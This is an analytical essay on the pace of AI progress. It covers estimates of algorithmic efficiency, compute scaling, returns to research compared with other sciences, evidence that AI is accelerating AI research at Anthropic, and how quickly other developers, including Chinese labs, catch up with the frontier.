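Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability took 10²⁵ operations to reach last year and takes a third as many this year, methods have become three times as efficient. A run of 10²⁵ operations with this year's methods then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, because last year's methods would have needed that many to match it.

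*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three. The estimate covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it excludes later gains from reinforcement learning.

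A later estimate uses benchmarks instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. Researchers can use the scale to compare old and new models even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark.

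Ho and colleagues then separated the effect of compute from that of algorithms. To measure the effect of compute, they compared models within Llama families, which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute increased by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. At the frontier, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute could explain. They estimated that matching this yearly algorithmic progress with compute alone would have taken e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute each year.

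The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because the Llama families produce different estimates. Llama 2 gives a factor of about four a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about twenty. The newer family improved less with extra compute, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and are more suspicious of the higher figure.

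MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, examined how fast other developers catch up. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The estimated reduction in compute is about 60-fold per year using a weighted average across the levels, and 16-fold using the median. For the following year, MIRI expected a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

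In the comments on the full LessWrong post, a reader argued that the method seemed unreliable because its detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000 times a year. The reader also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, since later developers could easily match them with less compute. When the post's author removed both models, the average fell only to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the point about the two models and agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up, but still thought the post's figures were too high, partly because newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks.

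Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy leaders, for instance by distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. A rate of 60 times a year therefore measures how fast a capability spreads once somebody has it.

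| Source | What it estimates | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | About 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, from benchmark scores | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (next-year forecast) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | About 10 times | 2 to 50 |

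All of these estimates rest on weak data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a few unusual models can produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The 2024 estimate also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, it is hard to tell which made their models better. In Epoch AI's essay, a researcher who worked on that estimate accepts that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

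Better data may also account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Algorithmic progress of ten times a year would add up to a million-fold gain over six years, and the two models' designs look too similar to explain all of it. But developers have spent billions of dollars on filtering text, generating new text and building training tasks.

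### Gains that appear only at large scale

Another explanation is that a new method can help a developer more when they have more compute. Ord assumed instead that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given quality by a constant factor and leave the poor returns to scale unchanged. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods and comparing how they improved with compute.

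Gundlach and colleagues began by removing modern features from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to see how much extra compute it needed without them. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the researchers didn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold. The 2024 estimate had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

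Next they compared three families of models at different sizes: modern transformers, transformers without the improvements made after 2017, and LSTMs, the networks that most language researchers used before transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The old and new transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later changes reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly than either. They needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a high loss, and about 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

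A small difference in exponents can produce this effect. Suppose the reducible loss falls as *C*^−0.08 with an old method and *C*^−0.10 with a new one. To match the new method at compute *C*, a developer using the old one needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.10/0.08), or *C*^1.25, so the saving grows as *C*^0.25. Each time developers use 10,000 times more compute, the saving becomes ten times larger without any new invention.

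Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured curves to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between parameters and data multiplied it by another 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

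If this is right, even the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Modern transformers with one later improvement, mixture of experts, gain about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, only because developers keep making the models larger. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant twofold saving, so there is no yearly progress. Someone could therefore keep measuring fast progress against an old method even if nobody found anything better than the current one.

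The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to models that use roughly 100,000 times as much. The two large changes would still account for most of the gain if the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured, but small experiments can't rule out that the curves bend at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at methods from 2023 and ran no experiments on data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

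*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stayed the same, they might have looked for and found methods that make better use of a fixed amount. The experiments can't show whether the finding reflects a limit on what algorithms can do or researchers' choices about which ones to look for, and the difference matters a great deal for any cap on compute.

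### What one year of progress buys

Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about four- to fivefold a year. With five times the compute and methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. Under Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss falls to 15^−0.154, or about 66%, of its earlier value, so a year's work removes about a third of it. If only the algorithms improved, a year's work would remove about 16%.

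| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cut in reducible loss with five times the compute | Cut with compute held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0% |
| 3 times | 34% | 16% |
| 6 times | 41% | 24% |
| 10 times | 45% | 30% |

With compute and algorithms together improving 15-fold a year, developers would halve the reducible loss in about 20 months. If compute were fixed and algorithms improved threefold a year, the same halving would take about four years. A freeze on compute would therefore slow progress by a factor of about two and a half, if researchers could keep finding algorithmic improvements at the same rate without larger machines.

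Besides that condition, the table assumes that an algorithmic gain is equally large at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt. If much of the past gain came from running transformers on ever larger machines, the last column overstates the progress possible without them. The calculation also assumes that developers have enough good text, divide their compute in the best way and improve only pretraining. With the refitted exponents, the second row would be 38% and 18%.

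### Comparison with measured ability

Loss has fallen slowly, but measures of what models can do have risen fast. One such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the method of Ho and colleagues with a different scale. Its best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model, a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5.

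Equal yearly gains in points can represent different gains in ability. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit of capability on their original scale corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, with a fairly close fit (R² = 0.85).

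By combining this with their result for the Llama families, we can estimate how compute affects the length of tasks a model can complete, rather than its loss. Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, which makes the time horizon roughly four times as long. The 90-fold increase that halves the reducible loss makes it about 16 times as long, or between 7 and 28 times, depending on which Llama family one uses. This estimate is rough because it combines two uncertain fits, but Ord's critics can use it to quantify their argument. Returns diminish on this measure too, since ten times the compute makes the time horizon less than ten times as long, but they diminish far more slowly than returns measured by loss.

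Time horizons have recently grown faster than this estimate predicts. Effective compute growing 15-fold a year should make them about five times as long each year. METR's January 2026 table shows them doubling every 89 days since 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of a little over four months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Even the slower rate is more than sevenfold a year. Either algorithms have been improving more than threefold a year, or reinforcement learning has added gains that a formula for pretraining leaves out. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising almost twice as fast around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been too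 low.

Neither measure can reliably show how fast ability is growing now. METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software work that a program can score, and an employer can't leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. The Epoch index combines every skill into one number, which hides differences between skills. Models from Anthropic, for example, do better on programming and worse on images than their overall scores predict. Both measures would also overstate progress if developers trained their models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

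### What this means for each sense of "easy"

The evidence most clearly shows that returns on investment are predictable. Developers can use small runs to forecast the loss of a much larger one, as Hoffmann and colleagues did successfully with Chinchilla. This makes it less risky to spend billions of dollars on a single run. But the predictability does not extend to particular abilities, and the faster progress since 2024 surprised even people who study the trends.

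There is also a fairly good case that the recipe for advanced AI is short. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes produced most of a decade's algorithmic gains, and an engineer can explain each in a paragraph. Finding such changes is harder than describing them and can take a long, expensive search, because a method that excels at large scale may look ordinary in a small test. LSTMs were only about 8 times less efficient in the easier of the two comparisons, and researchers without much compute could easily overlook an improvement whose benefits appear only at larger scale.

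These results give little evidence that there are many routes to advanced AI. They concern one route, training larger transformers on more data. In the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, only one change of architecture made a large difference to how well models scale. Ord thinks the inefficiency of current methods suggests that better ones exist, since people learn to think without reading the whole internet. That is a reason to expect another route, but nobody knows how long it would take to find.

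There is strong evidence that followers can reproduce an existing capability with much less computing power, although how quickly the requirement falls is very uncertain. Even at the low end of MIRI's results, a 16-fold reduction per year, a capability that needs 200,000 chips when it first appears would need only 12,500 a year later. MIRI's results come from a period when leading developers kept releasing new models that followers could learn from.

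Building AI has a low total cost only when it reproduces older capabilities. Each further halving of the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times the effective compute, so staying at the frontier becomes more expensive unless algorithms improve very quickly. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time, at a rate that depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve by two times a year, a training run that needs 200,000 chips today will need about 6,000 in five years. At three times a year it will need about 800, and at ten times a year, two. The last figure is almost certainly too low, because much of the gain from new methods disappears on small machines. But serious estimates include all three rates, so nobody can yet say whether advanced AI, once it exists, will stay within reach of only a few organisations for years or become affordable to thousands.

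## How AI research compares with other sciences

AI progress takes researchers as well as computing power, because people have to find the better methods. If each improvement takes more researchers and money than the last, developers could keep up a steady pace for years and then find that they can't afford to continue. Economists have measured how quickly these requirements grow in several other fields, so we can compare AI with them.

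### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay alone doesn't count as more research effort.

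The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for more than forty years, but by the end they needed over 18 times as many researchers to do so as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every ten years.

They found much the same in farming. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew fairly steadily while research effort rose by a factor of between 3 and more than 20, depending on the crop and which research they counted. In medicine, they compared the years of life saved from particular diseases with the number of clinical trials or journal articles. The economist Matt Clancy, reviewing the results in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that returns held steady or rose in some periods, mostly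 before 1990, but fell in the long run.

The decline is steepest for new drugs. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. Over the same period, chemists learned to make and test far more molecules. The paper's explanations include that a new drug has to improve on good, cheap ones already on the market, and that regulators have become more cautious. AI developers also have to beat older models, but they don't generally need a regulator's permission to run an experiment.

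Economists disagree about how to interpret such figures. Suppose a fixed number of researchers adds 2 bushels a year to the yield of an acre. The growth rate falls from 1.5% when the yield is 133 bushels to 1% when it reaches 200. According to an essay published by the OECD, Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find, while others would say that the same effort still produces the same gain. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because standard models of economic growth do.

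The cause is also disputed. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research have fallen but denies that this is because ideas are getting harder to find. If the cause were something like paperwork or badly run universities, a young field might escape the decline. But Nintil, a blog on science and technology, notes that a follow-up using the same method found a decline outside the United States too, so American institutions can't be the whole explanation.

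### The same measure for machine learning

In his 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Besiroglu compared progress on machine learning benchmarks with the number of researchers and found that each additional researcher was contributing less and less. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a study of papers published between 1983 and 2023, found that the average numbers of authors and citations per AI paper had risen. Both numbers rise in other sciences as research gets harder, but AI teams may also have grown because laboratories could afford to hire more people.

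Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used a standard equation for the growth of a technology:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^(−β) *I*^λ

- *A* is the level of the technology, such as how efficiently a program uses computing power, and *I* is research effort.
- β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology advances.
- λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more people work at once.
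- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The ratio *r* = λ/β is the return to research. Permanently doubling research effort eventually doubles the level of the technology if *r* is 1, but raises it by only about 19% if *r* is 0.25.

Erdil and his co-authors estimated an *r* of about 0.25 for the productivity of the American economy and 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Both estimates are uncertain. Research effort and productivity in the United States rose so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. The data are also consistent with the measured research having had no effect. For Stockfish, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

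*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the simple method, the only one available for frontier AI. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so research effort has roughly tripled each year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the return to research is about 1. If they become ten times as efficient, which is Epoch AI's higher guess, the return is about 2.

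| Field | Time for output to double | Time for research effort to double | Simple return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, early 1970s to 2014 | 2 years | 10 years | About 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1948–2014 | 49 years | 13 years | About 0.3 |
| Frontier AI, if algorithms improve 3 times a year | 8 months | 8 months | About 1 |
| Frontier AI, if algorithms improve 10 times a year | 4 months | 8 months | About 2 |

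On these figures, returns to research are higher in AI than in the economy as a whole, but lower than they were in chipmaking. The comparison with chips is loose, since transistor density and algorithmic efficiency are different kinds of output, and critics have questioned how Bloom and colleagues counted chip research. But it suggests that AI has improved so quickly largely because companies have rapidly increased their research effort. Research effort that triples every year grows 18-fold in under three years, while chipmakers took four decades to increase theirs by that much.

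We can also use the equation to estimate what would happen if research effort stopped growing. If *r* and λ both equal 1, and algorithms are initially improving at a rate that would triple their efficiency every year, a constant research effort would make them about 6.5 times as efficient after five years, compared with 243 times if the effort also tripled every year. So if this estimate is roughly right, the pace of AI progress depends on someone continuing to pay for much more research each year.

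### Why AI researchers learn quickly from experiments

An AI researcher can change a few lines of code, train a small model and know by the next day whether the change lowered its loss, while a wheat breeder has to wait for a harvest and a drug company can spend years on a clinical trial. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish test changes much as AI researchers do, by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one on volunteers' computers. Other researchers can repeat such experiments using copies of the code and data.

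According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), AI researchers once judged their work by peer review and theoretical agreement, as researchers in a basic science do. In the late 1980s, after disappointing results and funding cuts, the American government pushed them towards measurable progress on shared tasks. With automatically scored benchmarks, newcomers could see what to improve and whether they had succeeded. Koch and Peterson think this change made the achievements of deep learning possible, but also led researchers to concentrate on ever larger models and neglect problems such as explaining a model's decisions.

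As Sutton's examples showed, researchers can use a method without a theory of why it works. They have also published many of their best methods. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Transformers are now used for text, images and protein structures, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with others, whereas breeding a better wheat variety does not improve cotton.

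Some of these advantages are smaller at the frontier. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, and a small experiment can mislead researchers about what will work at large scale. Running many experiments is also expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and unreleased models.

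Fusion power is a useful contrast because its principles are just as well known. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusing hydrogen nuclei releases energy, and in the 1950s John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well confined the fuel must be for a power plant. From the 1960s to the 1990s, experimenters improved the product of temperature, density and confinement time about as fast as chipmakers improved chips. Then they needed a much larger machine, ITER, which governments signed an agreement to build in 2006. Its managers now expect research to begin in 2034.

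Fusion researchers had a short recipe, and for about thirty years their results improved steadily as they scaled it up. Progress slowed when each important experiment required a new machine that took decades to build. AI developers could face a milder version of this problem if their next gains depend on data centres that take many years to finance, build and supply with power.

### Whether AI is easy or well funded

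Fusion has also had much less money than AI. ITER's official cost is more than €20 billion, shared by several governments over decades. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

The four companies plan to spend $725 billion in one year, about four times the combined cost, in today's prices, of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, the largest crash programmes in American history. In a 2009 report for the Congressional Research Service, Deborah Stine put the full cost of the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion and that of Apollo at about $98 billion, in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by about half since then, which makes them roughly $34 billion and $150 billion today. Each programme took about 0.4%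 of America's GDP at its peak, while $725 billion is over 2% of it.

Only part of this money is research spending. The companies build data centres mainly to run services for customers, some of the money pays for things unrelated to AI, and much of it goes to projects outside the United States. The companies also expect to earn the money back, which nobody expected of Apollo. But the same chips can train models or serve customers, so commercial demand gives researchers access to far more equipment than a research budget would pay for.

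AI is unusual in that large amounts of extra money have reliably bought better models. Drug companies also greatly increased their spending over the decades but got fewer drugs for each dollar, so money alone doesn't explain AI's progress. It is fair to call this progress "easy" in the sense that developers know what to do with the next billion dollars, but misleading to suggest that they could have made the same progress without the extra money.

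The $725 billion is 77% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long, because by 2031 it would exceed $12 trillion a year, more than a third of America's current GDP. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, developers will have to find a cheaper source of research effort, most obviously AI itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026. Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR also held about 15 staff interviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

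METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

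The apparent acceleration warrants caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR says progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, could still explain the data from released models. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

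Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would like, although METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, it judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

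### Why the estimates can all be right

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. This can be consistent with METR's doubling, which includes every cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's contribution over the whole year was probably smaller.

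Anthropic and METR also based their estimates on different sets of models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 when it added newer internal models. The two may still disagree, because Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

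METR's estimate differs even more from those of Anthropic's employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company wouldn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Suppose salaries account for a third of research costs, as one estimate for training frontier models suggests. In a common economic model where labour's effect on output matches its share of costs, making everyone 12 times as productive multiplies research output by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

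To avoid surveys, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He argues that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher can accomplish. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Even a doubling per researcher would be a smaller gain for the company, for the reason given above.

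### When the feedback would sustain itself

A faster pace doesn't mean that AI has begun to drive its own progress without help. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors examine this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their rough estimate for recent years can be followed through one round of feedback:

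1. A new model scores one point higher on the Epoch index.
2. Researchers who use it get about 9% more done. This comes from Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.
3. With a return to research of 1, that extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 9% more efficient.
4. Algorithms that are 9% more efficient raise the next model's score by about 0.56 points.

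The 0.56 points lead to another 0.32, then 0.18, and the total approaches 2.3 points. Feedback of this strength more than doubles the effect of each outside improvement, but each round adds less than the last. For the process to sustain itself, one point would have to increase research output by about 15%. So METR can be right that Anthropic's progress has doubled even if Cunningham and his co-authors are right that the feedback wasn't yet self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It also warns that feedback could become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone can see progress accelerating.

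The margin between 9% and 15% isn't reassuring. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would put the true figure below 9%, but they also think it has been rising. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, those answers would mean the feedback had passed the threshold unless the newer model was at least 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. METR is right to distrust the answers, but nobody has a much better measurement.

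Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient would make the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it free would only double overall efficiency. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

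AI may also become much better at AI research than at other work. Researchers can automatically measure how fast a training program runs, so AI can improve it through many quick trials. It has fewer opportunities to learn whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. Cunningham and his co-authors think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in such narrow skills than across the whole economy, at least at first. But a system that became good enough at designing algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples, and the gains could then spread to work where trials are slow and expensive.

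## How soon others would build it if the leading companies held back

Whether others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", as Amodei claims, depends on who holds back. If one company stops, its closest rivals are other American companies with their own chips and researchers. If all the leading American companies stop, the closest rivals are Chinese companies that have been learning from them.

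For a single company, the evidence supports Amodei. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released flagship models within eleven days of one another in November 2025. GPT-5.1 scores 150.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9. The highest and lowest scores are about 4 points apart, roughly three months of progress at the frontier. If any one of these companies had stopped developing AI that autumn, the others would probably have made up the loss by the following spring.

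It is much harder to predict what would happen if all the leading companies slowed down together, because nobody has seen how other developers would do without a leader to follow.

### How far behind the followers are

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the same index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, so it has changed little.

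Other measurements are similar. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, American and British government testers judged Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be about six months behind on cyber skills, although Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models.

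These figures give the age of the American model that the newest Chinese one matches, but what matters for a race is how long the follower will take to match today's best model. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* uses this second measure, defining the gap as the time one country needs to develop the same capabilities as another. The two measures can differ a lot. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, just behind the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. But DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December, scored only 144.6, still below o3 more than seven months after o3 came out. Each score could be off by two or three points, which is equivalent to about two months of progress.

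Release dates also make followers look closer than they are. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them to the public. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the wait often lasts months. The analysis adds two months to the American lead to account for this, because Chinese companies tend to release models as soon as they can.

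Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It has little data, and some of the difference may be because testers ran the Chinese models through outside providers that degraded their performance.

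### What followers take from a leader

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) argue that people deciding whether to slow down should ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models.

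ChinaTalk compares following the leading companies to drafting in a bicycle race, where a rider close behind the leader can keep up with less effort. Followers can wait until a leader has shown that a method works, then skip the failed experiments. Suppliers of training tasks charge leading companies a premium for the newest ones and sell them to others months later at a much lower price. A company that waits could therefore spend much less than an equally skilled leader to reach the same result.

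Followers would keep some of these advantages if the leaders slowed down. They would have fewer new models and ideas to copy, but they could still rent American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* forecasts that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If American companies trained less and nobody restricted who could rent the idle chips, Chinese developers might get more computing power than before. A slowdown combined with chip controls could therefore affect followers very differently from a slowdown alone.

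### How independent past replications were

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, in a paper that gave the model's size, design and sources of training text. DeepMind trained its larger Gopher model in November and December 2020, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022. So one rival needed about seven months and another almost two years, although both were rich companies. Neither needed GPT-3's weights or outputs, but both knew before they spent the money that a model of this size would work and how OpenAI had trained it.

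OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* finds that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. Secrecy may have slowed Meta down, but so may the need for much more computing power.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but hid the model's full reasoning and didn't explain the training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far fewer chips, released R1 four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, though it didn't fully match the closed ones.

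DeepSeek could not have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI didn't show it. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, and published the method. This is the best evidence that a follower can develop an important technique knowing little more than that it works. R1 may still have benefited from American models, since comparisons of characteristic words and phrases suggest that DeepSeek used text generated by OpenAI's models. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons.

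The four months also understate OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, companies with plenty of chips mainly needed someone to show them which approach to try.

Epoch AI describes a similar case in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with unprecedented accuracy in 2020, but for months other researchers knew only the outline of its design. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using perhaps half the computing power. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

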